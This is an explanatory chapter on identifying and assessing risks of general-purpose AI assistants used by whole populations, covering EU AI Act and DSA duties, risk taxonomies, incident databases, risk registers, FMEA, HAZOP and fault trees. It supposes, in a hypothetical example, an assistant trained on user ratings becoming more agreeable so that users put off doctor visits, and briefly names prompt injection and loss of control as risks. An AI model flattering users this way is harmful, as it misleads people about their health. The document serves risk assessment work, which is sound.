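# Identifying and assessing the risks of AI systems used by whole populations

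## What population-scale use changes, and who must assess it

Risk assessment means finding out what damage a technology could do, how likely that damage is and how bad it would be, preferably before anything goes wrong. Engineers developed its methods for reactors, chemical plants and aircraft, which have a known purpose, a limited number of sites and trained operators. A general-purpose AI assistant has none of these, and anyone can open it and ask it anything. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI integrates advertisements into ChatGPT's image generation feature* reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. That is roughly one person in seven worldwide.

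An AI system is used at population scale when so large a share of a country's or the world's people use it that an assessor must consider its effects on society as well as on individual users. There is no exact threshold, though European law sets one for its own purposes at 45 million monthly users in the EU. The assessor is usually the developer, who has the unreleased model and the records of past conversations. Regulators, auditors and outside researchers do parts of the work with whatever access they can get.

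### Hazard, harm, exposure and risk

People often confuse the terms hazard, harm, exposure and risk scenario, and this leads to mistakes. A hazard is a state or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. Harm is damage to people, groups, institutions or property. Suppose an assistant sometimes gives the adult dose of a painkiller when a parent asks about a toddler. The wrong reply is the hazard, and liver damage to the toddler is the harm. The harm occurs only if the parent has the drug at home, believes the reply and doesn't read the packet. Exposure is the number of people, conversations or replies that meet such conditions, and a risk scenario describes the whole chain from hazard to harm. A developer that counts wrong replies has measured the hazard but may not know how many children it hurt, while a poison centre that counts sick children may never learn what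 their parents had read.

For risk, the usual reference is a paper from the first issue of the journal *Risk Analysis*. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, split "what is the risk?" into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what follows if it happens? An answer to all three is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its likelihood *l* and its consequences *x*. Risk is the set of all the triplets:

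R = {⟨s₁, l₁, x₁⟩, ⟨s₂, l₂, x₂⟩, …}

TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* also gives the more familiar formula, which multiplies the probability of an event by its consequences to give an expected loss, for example in euros per year. This is useful for budgeting, but it loses information. Imagine one fault that is certain to cost 10 million people a euro each this year, and another that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing 10 billion euros of damage. Both have an expected loss of 10 million euros, but the developer can easily refund the first, while the second might bankrupt it and many others. The set distinguishes between the two. Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst writing in 2025, similarly describes risk by the whole probability distribution of outcomes, and she observes that qualitative assessments generally end in adjectives such as "small". The EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article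 3*, defines risk as a "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity, which fits either approach.

Kaplan and Garrick also extended their definition to cover uncertainty and completeness. Completeness is the share of the important hazards that an assessment has found. If an assessment omits an important scenario, its total risk estimate is too low, however carefully the analyst has estimated everything else, and the analyst cannot tell this from the numbers.

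The work falls into steps that follow the three questions. Identification produces the scenarios. Analysis supplies a likelihood and a consequence for each. Evaluation compares the result with some standard and ends in a decision about whether the risk is acceptable. (AI developers also use "evaluation" for a test of a model, such as a set of dangerous questions with a score at the end. A test of that kind belongs to analysis. It can inform the decision about acceptability, and people sometimes mistake it for the decision.)

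### An invented assistant, and four effects of scale

A hypothetical assistant has 500 million weekly users and writes 10 billion replies a week, an average of 20 per user. For the next version, its developer plans to train it partly on users' ratings of earlier replies, so that it learns to produce more of what people liked, and to let it remember earlier conversations. The assessor has to work out what each change would do across 500 million people, even though neither sounds dangerous.

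At ten billion replies a week, a failure that occurs in 1 of 100 million replies happens about 100 times a week, or once every hour and 40 minutes. In a pilot with 10,000 users, the same model would produce it about once in ten years. The failure becomes routine only because the model is used more. A single user with 20 replies a week would wait some 96,000 years on average to meet it, so users and engineers cannot tell from their own experience whether it exists. A test of a million replies would miss it about 99 times out of 100 (the statistics of estimating such rates come later). Failures cluster around particular questions, languages or kinds of user, so the 100 bad replies a week may all go to the same few thousand people.

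Users of one assistant also share one model, which exposes them to correlated failure, where many users or organisations suffer the same error because they rely on the same or similar models. Suppose a million people want to know whether two medicines are safe together. If each asks a different adviser, and each adviser independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, then about 10,000 people get a bad answer, give or take a hundred or so. If they all ask a single model that gives everyone the same answer and has a 1% chance of being wrong, then most likely nobody gets a bad answer, but there is a 1% chance that all million do. The expected number of bad answers is 10,000 in both cases, so the product alone doesn't distinguish them, which is a good reason to keep the set of triplets as well. Real assistants fall between these extremes, because a model's replies vary from one sampling to the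 next and people word their questions differently. Sharing a model also means that one correction reaches everyone, as does one bad update if the developer moves all 500 million users to the new version at once.

Small average effects can add up across a population even if a reviewer would not call any single reply a failure. For example, training on ratings might make the new version slightly more agreeable, and as a result one user in a thousand might put off a visit to the doctor that they would otherwise have made that year. Among 500 million users, that is 500,000 people. A trial with 2,000 users would include about two of them, and nobody could tell them apart from the many people who put off visits for other reasons. Searching the logs for errors would not find them either, because each conversation might look kind and reasonable. The assistant presumably also sends some people to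 the doctor who would have stayed at home, so an assessor has to count both groups to estimate the overall effect.

At this scale, the uses and users become too varied to list. A hundred languages, 1,000 subjects and ten kinds of user (such as a child, a pharmacist or someone in crisis) already make a million combinations, with an average of 10,000 replies a week in each. Many combinations will have almost no replies, and a few will have far more than the average. Memory adds to the variety because the reply now also depends on what the user told the assistant in earlier conversations, so two people who type the same words no longer give the model the same input. A tester with a new account is therefore testing conditions that few regular users encounter. The AI Act covers unplanned uses under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means departures from the intended purpose that result from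 foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. This concept suits a product with a narrow purpose, but when the purpose is to answer whatever people ask, it is hard to list the intended uses, let alone the unintended ones.

### Duties under the AI Act and its Code of Practice

Two European Union laws require parts of this work. The AI Act places duties on the providers of AI models, the companies that develop a model and put it on the market. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release, places duties on the providers of online services. Both laws use the term "systemic risk" differently from people who study finance and networks, who use it to mean the risk that linked or similar parts of a system fail together.

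A systemic risk under the AI Act is one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the model. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

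So the trigger is computing power, and the number of users is secondary. The experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice called frontier capability the core of the definition, in a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under it. On their reading, a harm that a mediocre model would also cause, simply by being popular, is probably not a systemic risk under the Act. Reach enters the definition as a cause of market impact and does not remove the condition about capabilities, though one can argue the other way from the word "reach". If the invented assistant ran on a small, cheap model, its 500 million users might not be enough to bring it under these rules.

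The duties are binding on providers that fall under them. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four from Article 55 of the Act: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office began to enforce the Act on 2 August 2026.

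The Act contains little detail on how to assess a risk. The Code of Practice provides that detail. It is voluntary, but providers that sign it commit to following its procedure. A provider that does not sign, as Meta announced in 2025 that it would not, must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

Signatories to the Safety and Security chapter carry out a full assessment at least before they place a model on the market. They start by identifying risks. They must consider four specified risks, which CSET names as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must then look for others, such as risks to public health, safety or fundamental rights, using incident records, knowledge of similar models, monitoring after release and information from the AI Office. For each risk, they write scenarios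 of an "appropriate" number and level of detail.

Analysis under the Code has five parts, which may overlap. The provider gathers information from outside the model, such as scientific literature, incident databases and interviews with experts or ordinary people. It tests the model, and some of this testing must be open-ended to look for unexpected behaviour. It models how the scenarios could unfold, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and continues monitoring after release. The estimate may be a probability distribution or a score such as "moderate", which is the kind of adjective Paté-Cornell described.

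The provider next decides whether the risks are acceptable, using measurable risk tiers it set in advance. The tiers are defined by what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The provider adds a safety margin for whatever the tests may have missed, and proceeds only if it finds each risk and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and return to risk identification. CSET points out that providers choose for themselves how much risk to accept, although having to choose in advance makes it harder to change the limit when a launch is near.

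This procedure is much more demanding than a checklist and corresponds closely to Kaplan and Garrick's questions, but it fits the effects of scale less well. Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control mostly concern what a capable model could do, or help somebody do, in one very bad case. Of the four specified risks, only harmful manipulation readily covers a slight influence on a great many people. Other slight effects on many people are covered only if the provider's own search identifies them. The Code gives a basis for including them, since one recital commits signatories to extrapolate current adoption rates when they identify systemic risks. But a tier based on capability does not change when the number of users doubles. For risks outside the four, a provider may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable, so it could choose one based on exposure, though it is not required to.

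Incident reporting has a similar gap. Under the Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Some of the 500,000 postponed visits to the doctor might well lead to deaths, but it is hard to see who would report them, because no single conversation stands out as the incident.

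### The Digital Services Act and the designation of ChatGPT

The DSA comes much closer to population scale because its strictest tier depends on the number of users. Article 33, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, covers online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated and that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission must adjust the threshold if the EU's population grows or shrinks by 5% or more.

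Providers of designated services have a binding duty under Article 34 to identify, analyse and assess systemic risks in the EU from the design, functioning or use of the service "and its related systems". The law does not define these risks by capability at all. Prighter gives the four categories that every assessment must include:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, among them privacy, freedom of expression, media pluralism, non-discrimination and the rights of the child;
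- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious consequences for people's physical and mental well-being.

A gradual change in how millions of people look after their health fits easily into the last category. Providers must also consider regional and linguistic differences, and how their algorithms, advertising and data practices affect each risk. They repeat the assessment at least once a year and before introducing functions likely to have a critical impact. For the invented assistant, those functions could well include memory.

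On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot to receive that designation (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI had declared that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 159.1 million monthly EU users in the six months to 31 March 2026 (Search Engine Journal, 2026), more than three times the threshold. The count for the six months to 30 September is about 185.6 million, some 17% higher (OpenAI, *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*). Both figures are OpenAI's own, and the Commission publishes such counts without endorsing the method behind them (PPC Land, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*).

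The additional duties are binding and begin four months after notification. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) gives the deadline as January 2027, while PPC Land gives it as the end of December 2026. The duties include outside audits and Commission supervision, which are covered in the later discussion of how others check an assessment.

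"Search engine" is an odd label for ChatGPT, because many conversations with it involve no search. The DSA's definition, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* (2026), covers services that let users search in principle all websites and that return results "in any format". The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the declared search users are only a part of ChatGPT's EU users and that the decision does not appear to separate the product's functions. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which OpenAI would then have to assess, but they regard the question as open. The answer matters because someone who confides in the assistant every night for a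 year may never trigger a web search, and effects on mental well-being would show up in that sort of use.

Other companies' assessments have had mixed results. According to Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, generative AI now features throughout the large platforms' 2026 risk reports. Google, for example, added risks concerning people who use AI to think about suicide and people who form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. But Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok, a chatbot available on the platform that some users used in late 2025 and early 2026 to undress children in photographs. She counts at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse that users made with Grok and spread on X. In her view, X had to assess Grok whether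 it was part of the service or a related system. X had a binding duty and a list of risks that plainly included this one, but it missed the hazard three years in a row because it left the chatbot out of its assessments.

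## Setting the boundary and collecting the known hazards

X missed the Grok hazard because it drew the boundary of its assessments in the wrong place. The boundary separates what an assessment covers from what it leaves out. An assessor has to draw it before looking for hazards, and can easily do so without much thought because the team requesting the assessment already has a name for what it builds. An AI assistant has at least four possible boundaries: the model, the product, the whole service, or the service together with its users and the institutions around it.

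### Four places to draw the boundary

For the invented assistant, each of these boundaries leaves something out:

| Boundary | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network that turns text into a reply | Remembered facts about one family member turn up in an answer about another, because the memory is stored outside the model |
| Product | The model, the developer's standing instructions to it, memory, web search, filters and the app | Users give higher ratings to replies that agree with them, and training on those ratings makes the next version more agreeable |
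| Service | The product and the way the developer runs it, including ratings, retraining, updates, monitoring and user support | A clinic answers patients' messages with the same assistant, so a patient who checks the clinic's advice at home gets the same error twice |
| Service with users and institutions | All of the above, plus users' habits, families, clinics, schools, employers and news publishers | Little in principle, but the developer can observe and control only a small part of it |

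There are good reasons to prefer a narrow boundary. A tester can put the same question to a model many times and change one thing at a time. Nobody can do that with a country's clinics, and when people's behaviour changes there, the assistant is only one of many possible causes. A wide boundary can also make an assessment so broad that nobody is responsible for it.

A sensible compromise is to look for hazards within the widest boundary and then test each one within the narrowest boundary that contains all of its causes. The model alone is enough to test whether the assistant gives the correct dose of a painkiller for a toddler. Testing for the mix-up between family members requires the product with memory switched on. To observe the assistant becoming more agreeable, the developer has to run at least one round of rating and retraining, and only somebody who knows which software the clinic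 uses can find the clinic's repeated error. The assessor should also write down what the assessment excludes, why, and who else covers it, if anyone does. If X had been required to do this, it would have had to state that it was leaving out Grok, and somebody might have objected.

### What did the Commission designate?

A similar question has arisen in law about how much of ChatGPT the EU designated as a search engine. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, interprets the decision as covering only the part that retrieves information, not the conversational part. Search Engine Journal, in *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, interprets it as designating "ChatGPT itself".

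The Commission's label of "hybrid service" doesn't settle this. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission will be able to examine the functionalities behind ChatGPT and related systems "where applicable", but people disagree about where that is. Vermeulen and Lemoine recall that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking component and not for its messaging service, which seems to favour the narrow reading. But they add that even if the chat function is excluded, OpenAI's duty to assess the search function extends far into the model, because the training data and the ranking of outputs affect what information people get. The duty would also cover how ChatGPT chooses and cites its sources, which matters to news publishers.

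Some months before the decision, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) had proposed a different classification in *Between Search and Platform*. They argue that ChatGPT is a hybrid of a search engine and an online platform. It performs the core functions of search, and it also stores what users type and the custom versions of ChatGPT they build, so in their view it meets the law's definition of a hosting service. On that view, stored conversations could come within the law whether or not the assistant searches the web. A drawback of the platform label is that, as Stan points out, it carries a safe harbour, which protects hosts from liability for content their users supply.

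Suppose the invented assistant had the same designation. A user talks to it for an hour about chest pains, and it reassures them. The user then asks when the nearest clinic opens, and the assistant searches the web. On the narrow reading, only the last reply clearly belongs to the service that the developer must assess, but any harm came from the earlier conversation. The law sets a minimum, and a developer that wants to know how its assistant affects people has to choose a wider boundary than the narrow reading requires.

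### Published taxonomies and the MIT repository

Once the boundary is fixed, the assessor can collect the hazards that others have already described. The quickest source is a taxonomy, a classified list of risks. Dozens exist. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compiles other people's lists into the largest collection.

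The team registered their method in advance and in April 2024 searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and seven preprint servers. With additions from reference lists and experts, this gave 17,288 different records. They screened 7,945 of them and stopped when machine-learning software indicated that the rest were unlikely to be relevant. They read 91 documents in full, and 43 qualified. By December 2025, another 31 documents recommended by experts had qualified. The team copied every category and subcategory of risk from these 74 documents, in the original words where possible, into a database of 1,725 entries. The first version, in August 2024, had about 770 entries from 43 documents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), so the collection more than doubled in 16 months.

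Slattery and colleagues classify the entries in two ways. Their Causal Taxonomy describes how a risk arises: whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Of the entries they could classify, they attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to humans, and 62% concerned the time after deployment. The Domain Taxonomy divides risks by subject into seven domains:

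- discrimination and toxicity;
- privacy and security;
- misinformation;
- malicious actors and misuse;
- human-computer interaction, such as relying too much on an AI system;
- socioeconomic and environmental harm;
- AI system safety, failures and limitations.

These domains have 24 subdomains. For each classification, the team tried to sort the entries with an existing scheme and changed the scheme until the entries fit.

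An average framework covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains. The least comprehensive covers one and the most comprehensive covers 20. An assessor who picks one respectable taxonomy and works through it will therefore typically never consider two-thirds of the subjects that other people have thought worth listing. Only 7% of the frameworks include risks from several AI systems interacting, for example. The figure of 8 out of 24 is probably flattering as well, since the team built the subdomains from the same frameworks. If no framework mentions a hazard, its absence doesn't lower anybody's score. (How to estimate what a list has missed is a separate problem, which comes later.)

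The repository is a good checklist for avoiding the omission of whole subjects. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* explains that each entry comes with quotations and page numbers, so an assessor can go back to the argument behind it. However, the repository doesn't give the likelihood or severity of any risk, or how risks interact. The search also excluded documents about a single sector, such as medicine, and documents in languages other than English. These are serious gaps for an assistant that answers medical questions in a hundred languages. The developer would find "overreliance and unsafe use" in the repository, with a description that mentions medical emergencies, but would still have to work out that training on ratings might lead people to put off seeing a doctor.

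A law is a poor substitute for a taxonomy of hazards, because many legal requirements do not describe a hazard. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) split the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems into 87 requirements, and four raters classified each one. These rules are separate from the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Only a minority of the requirements dealt with a source of risk specific to AI, such as incomplete training data. Most concerned the provider's organisation or its documents, for example a duty to include its contact details in the instructions.

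### Incident databases

Incident databases are better than taxonomies for finding out how a hazard turns into a harm, because they record what people say has happened, while taxonomies mostly record what researchers think could happen. The best known is the AI Incident Database, to which anyone can submit a report. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes a companion tool that uses a language model to sort 1,600 of these incidents by risk, cause, harm and severity. Some researchers have built taxonomies directly from incidents. The repository now includes one by Li and colleagues, based on 499 incidents with generative AI, and one from the research organisation MITRE, based on 135 incidents with chatbots. The MITRE list would be a sensible place to start for the invented assistant.

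The databases are much less reliable as a guide to which hazards are common. Reporting is voluntary, so an incident is included only if somebody notices it, connects it with AI and reports it. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, about half of the reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images. That share may exceed their share of the harm, because a fake video of a politician is easy to recognise and makes a good news story. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* found only one incident with more than negligible direct damage to the environment, although environmental harm is one of the repository's 24 subdomains. Diffuse harm, such as damage from many data centres or half a million postponed visits to the doctor, seldom has a specific date and victim to report.

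The individual records are uncertain too. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and found that some uncertainty about causes, severity and the extent of harm is unavoidable. The database also mixes chatbots with self-driving cars and other technologies, which makes patterns very hard to see, Simon Mylius, who worked on the MIT tool, told TIME. The tool should help, but the team has so far only spot-checked the language model's classifications. An assessor should therefore use these databases as a source of scenarios and not rely on their percentages.

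### Starting from what people do

Another approach is to begin with what people use the system for. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) argues that which of a model's risks matter depends on its use. An occasional error in a summary is a small problem if the document is a film review and a large one if it is a contract. Taxonomies list the risks, and benchmarks (standard tests with a score) measure some of them, but neither identifies which risks are relevant to a given use.

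Their method, developed at IBM Research, is a set of questionnaires. They took five risks from IBM's own taxonomy, including false statements, toxic output and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads). A panel of five AI risk researchers, one of them a co-author of the paper, decided when in development each risk could be recognised and under what conditions it might apply. The panel identified 14 conditions, between one and five per risk. The team then turned these into plain questions for three stages: defining the use, obtaining a model and building the system.

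Their worked example is a chatbot that answers questions in the visitor centre of a tourist attraction. The project owner answers that people will type to the chatbot and see its replies, and that some might be malicious, so the questionnaire flags prompt injection. A data scientist then checks whether the model's supplier screened the training data for toxic material. If the documents don't mention it, the authors recommend flagging toxic output as well, because there is no evidence against that risk. Reviewers then decide which flagged risks are relevant.

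This suits a chatbot with one purpose. The paper demonstrates the method on a few risks and doesn't test whether teams that use it find more hazards than teams that don't. It leaves out effects on jobs, communities and the environment because these don't belong to any part of the system. According to the paper, a full assessment would need another method for those effects. In terms of the four boundaries, the questionnaires cover the product and its immediate users.

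A general-purpose assistant has too many uses for anyone to fill in a questionnaire for each. The developer has to find out how people use it, and the best source is the records of past conversations. Suppose the developer of the invented assistant draws a random sample of 100,000 replies, with names removed, and finds that 40 of them answer a question about a medicine dose for a child. Out of 10 billion replies a week, that would be about 4 million. In 10 of the 40, the parent never mentioned the child's age or weight, which suggests about 1 million such replies a week. Because of sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 million. Without the records, a team would not have guessed these numbers and might not have thought of the use at all.

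Records are also incomplete. They don't show what a parent did after closing the app, and people who stopped using the assistant after a bad experience no longer appear in them. They contain nothing about memory, because the current version doesn't have it. A sample of 100,000 will usually miss a use that accounts for one reply in a million, even though that use would produce 10,000 replies a week. The developer can partly make up for this by sampling more heavily from high-stakes conversations, such as those about medicine or with children.

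### Asking affected people, and asking a language model

Some hazards are obvious to the people they affect and to few others. A nurse at a poison centre, for example, knows which two medicines parents confuse at night. *AI assurance?* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey of assessment methods, describes the usual way to collect such knowledge. The assessor holds a workshop or discussion, gives participants a set of prompts and records their answers. The prompts may be a list of human rights, the known problems of a technology, or scenarios such as the worst case, a system failure and deliberate misuse.

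The results depend on who takes part. In Canada's assessment process for government algorithms, the project team answers an online questionnaire with 48 questions about risk and 33 about mitigation. In a process for Britain's National Health Service, a panel of patients, doctors and nurses helps judge which risks matter most. Patients and project teams will probably worry about different things, because patients know what it is like to depend on the system and project teams know how it works. IBM's questionnaire asks about people the model affects even if they never use it. For the assistant, these would include toddlers, doctors' receptionists and teachers who mark homework.

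A workshop can't represent 500 million people, and participants can only describe what they have noticed or can imagine. No patient would report that the assistant had made her 0.1% less likely to see a doctor. Panels are most useful for working out how a hazard leads to harm, because participants can describe what they have at home, whom they trust, and what they do when the assistant's reply contradicts the instructions on a packet.

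Language models can suggest many more hazards than a workshop has time for. An assessor could have a model propose ten ways things might go wrong for each combination of subject and kind of user. Piorkowski and colleagues mention two research tools of this type. One, by Herdel and colleagues, helps people imagine the uses and risks of an AI technology. The other, Farsight, by Wang and colleagues (2024), shows people possible harms while they write the prompts for a new application. Wang and colleagues designed it with the help of 10 people who build prototypes of such applications and tested it with 42. After using it, participants were better at identifying potential harms on their own.

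That result is encouraging about people's imagination, but it doesn't establish how many of the suggested harms are realistic or which ones the model missed. Models learn from published text, including the published taxonomies, so they may well reproduce the same gaps. Using the assistant's own model adds a further danger, because if it lacks the information that two medicines are unsafe together, it won't suggest that it might give the wrong answer about them. As an inexpensive check on whether the model contributes anything beyond volume, the developer could mix its suggestions with those from a workshop, hide where each came from, and have specialists mark which are plausible, specific and new.

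### One entry in the register

The assessor collects the results in a risk register, a table with one row per scenario. Here is an invented entry for the planned version of the assistant, using the figures from the sample above:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The assistant bases a medicine dose on a remembered adult when the question is about a child |
| Trigger | Memory is on and contains an adult's age, weight or prescription. A parent asks for a dose without giving the child's age or weight |
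| People exposed | About 1 million replies a week to questions of this kind (range 0.5 to 1.8 million). Fewer people than that, since some ask more than once. Unknown: how many of them will have an adult's details in memory |
| Path to harm | The reply gives the adult dose. The parent has the drug at home, believes the reply and doesn't read the packet. The child takes an overdose and suffers liver damage |
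| Evidence | A random sample of 100,000 replies from the current version, which has no memory. 200 staged conversations with the new version, of which three gave the adult dose. No known injuries |
| Owner | The head of the memory team, who can hold back the feature. A children's pharmacist reviews the entry |

A tester can use this entry immediately, because the trigger describes what to set up and the hazard describes what to look for. Exposure is listed separately from the hazard, so the estimate of affected people can be updated without rewriting the rest. The three failures in 200 conversations show that the mix-up can happen, but they don't mean that 1.5% of real parents would get the wrong dose, since the testers designed those conversations to provoke it. The entry still lacks likelihood and severity, which require their own methods. The owner has to be someone with the authority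 to change the product. If the field lists only "safety team", the entry may go unaddressed for a year while everyone assumes that someone else is dealing with it.

### How lists go wrong

Lists of risks often mix causes with harms. The MIT repository's subdomains include "competitive dynamics" and "lack of transparency", which are causes, alongside "environmental harm", which is a harm. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap and that some risks belong to several. This is harmless in a catalogue but distorts an assessment. Suppose a developer rushes a release to beat a competitor and skips a test of the memory feature, and as a result a child gets an adult dose. An assessor working from a list of categories could record this as three risks (competition, lack of robustness and false information), when it is one scenario with three stages. Scoring each one and adding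 the scores would count the same harm three times.

Other entries are too vague to test. Slattery and colleagues could not classify some entries, such as "damage to political and economic institutions" and just "Governance - Regulation", which didn't explain how regulation was a risk. An equally vague entry for the assistant would be "poor medical advice", because nobody could design a test for it or establish that the developer had fixed it. A useful rule is that two people who read an entry separately should agree on which replies are examples of it.

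Duplicates are hard to avoid when an assessor combines several sources. The repository's 1,725 entries come from 74 overlapping documents, so they describe far fewer than 1,725 different risks. Slattery and colleagues observe that people also use one name for different risks, so sorting by name doesn't solve the problem. "Privacy" can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to a government using AI to watch people, and these risks have different victims and remedies. The assessor should compare triggers and paths to harm, and merge two entries only if both match.

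The hardest mistake to notice is choosing categories because they are easy to measure. Several of the five risks that Piorkowski and colleagues selected had no benchmark, so the team relied on its expert panel for them. A less patient team might have dropped those risks. A developer can count swear words in 10 billion replies overnight, but finding out whether people see their doctor less often might take a year and the cooperation of a health service. Repeatedly choosing what is easy to measure fills the register with risks like swearing. It is better to keep harder-to-measure risks, such as postponed doctor's visits, in the register and write "no test yet" in the evidence field, so that the people who decide on the release know that nobody has checked.

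## Deriving hazards from how the system works

Every hazard in the risk register so far came from someone who had already seen, imagined or written it down. Hazard analysis, a structured procedure for deriving hazards from a description of the system, can add others. Engineers in aviation, chemicals and nuclear power have used versions of it for decades. Each version makes assumptions about the system, several of which do not hold for a general-purpose assistant.

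### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) turns a list of everything a system or its parts are supposed to do into a ranked list of the ways each could go wrong. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe seven steps. The analyst lists the functions and works out how each can fail. They then score the severity of the effect from 1 to 10, how often the cause is likely to occur, and how well existing checks would detect the failure (in most versions, 10 means they almost certainly wouldn't). Finally, they multiply the three scores into a "risk priority number" and decide what to do about the failures with the highest numbers.

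For the painkiller mix-up in the register, an analyst might give 9 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 8 for detection, which multiply to 216. A swear word in a reply might get 2, 6 and 2, which multiply to 24. That ranking seems right, but the scores are poorly suited to population scale. Many occurrence scales reserve their lowest scores for failures rarer than about one in a million. That is sensible for a car part, but for the assistant, a rate of one in a million would still mean 10,000 bad replies a week.

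FMEA also assumes that harm comes from a part failing to do its job. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) explains that engineers built the method for hardware, where parts break at random and at measured rates. Software doesn't wear out, and a bug has a definite cause and remains until somebody changes the design. AI models are even harder to analyze this way, because their developers design how a model learns but not what it learns.

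So FMEA suits the parts of the assistant that have a definite job, such as the memory store or a filter for dangerous requests. It is much less useful for the model itself, because nobody can list everything the model is supposed to do. Thomas (2024) also points out, in training slides on hazard analysis, that dividing a system into functions doesn't reveal a function that is missing or one that is unsafe as designed. Training on users' ratings could be unsafe as designed, because it might do the most harm when it works perfectly.

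### HAZOP and its guide words

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) for their plants. Working from a drawing of the plant, a team picks one section, such as a cooling pipe, and writes down its design intention, for example to carry ten litres of water a minute. The team then works through a fixed list of guide words, asking what would happen if the pipe carried *no* water, *more* water, *less* water, something *as well as* water, something *other than* water, or water in *reverse*. For each deviation that could occur, the team records the causes, the consequences and any safeguards.

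One step in the assistant's planned memory feature suits this method well. When a user asks about somebody's health, the software should pass the model the saved details about that person:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| No | The software passes nothing | The reply ignores an allergy that the user saved last month |
| More | It passes everything the user has ever saved | The reply mentions a pregnancy while a colleague is looking at the screen |
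| Part of | It passes the person's weight but not their kidney disease | The dose suits the weight and harms the kidneys |
| As well as | It passes the father's weight along with the daughter's | The daughter gets an adult dose |
| Other than | It passes the details of a different family member | The advice fits the wrong person |
| Late | It passes a weight from two years ago | The dose is too low for a child who has grown |

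The register contained only the fourth of these. The method works here because the software has a precisely defined function, so a team can identify deviations from it. By contrast, the model is meant, roughly, to give a helpful reply, and "a less helpful reply" covers nearly everything that could go wrong without identifying any particular failure. The guide word "more" might lead a team to consider replies that agree with people too much, but only if somebody had specified how much the assistant should agree with them. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) points to an earlier HAZOP for computer vision, where it is easier to say what the software should do.

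### Fault trees and bow ties

A fault tree starts with one bad outcome and works backwards to its causes. The analyst puts the outcome at the top and joins the events below it with gates. An AND gate means all of the events must happen, and an OR gate means any one is enough. The tree shows which combinations of events lead to the outcome. Given a probability for each event, the analyst can also calculate the probability of the outcome.

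Suppose the outcome is that a parent gives a toddler an adult dose because of the assistant. Three events must all occur: the reply gives the adult dose, the parent has the drug at home, and the parent doesn't check the packet. The wrong reply has an OR gate under it, because either a mixed-up memory or a web page about adults could cause it. By the register's estimate, about 1 million replies a week go to parents who haven't given the child's age or weight. If 1 in 1,000 of these replies gives the adult dose, half of the parents have the drug, and 1 in 10 doesn't check the packet, multiplying these through the tree gives 50 such doses a week.

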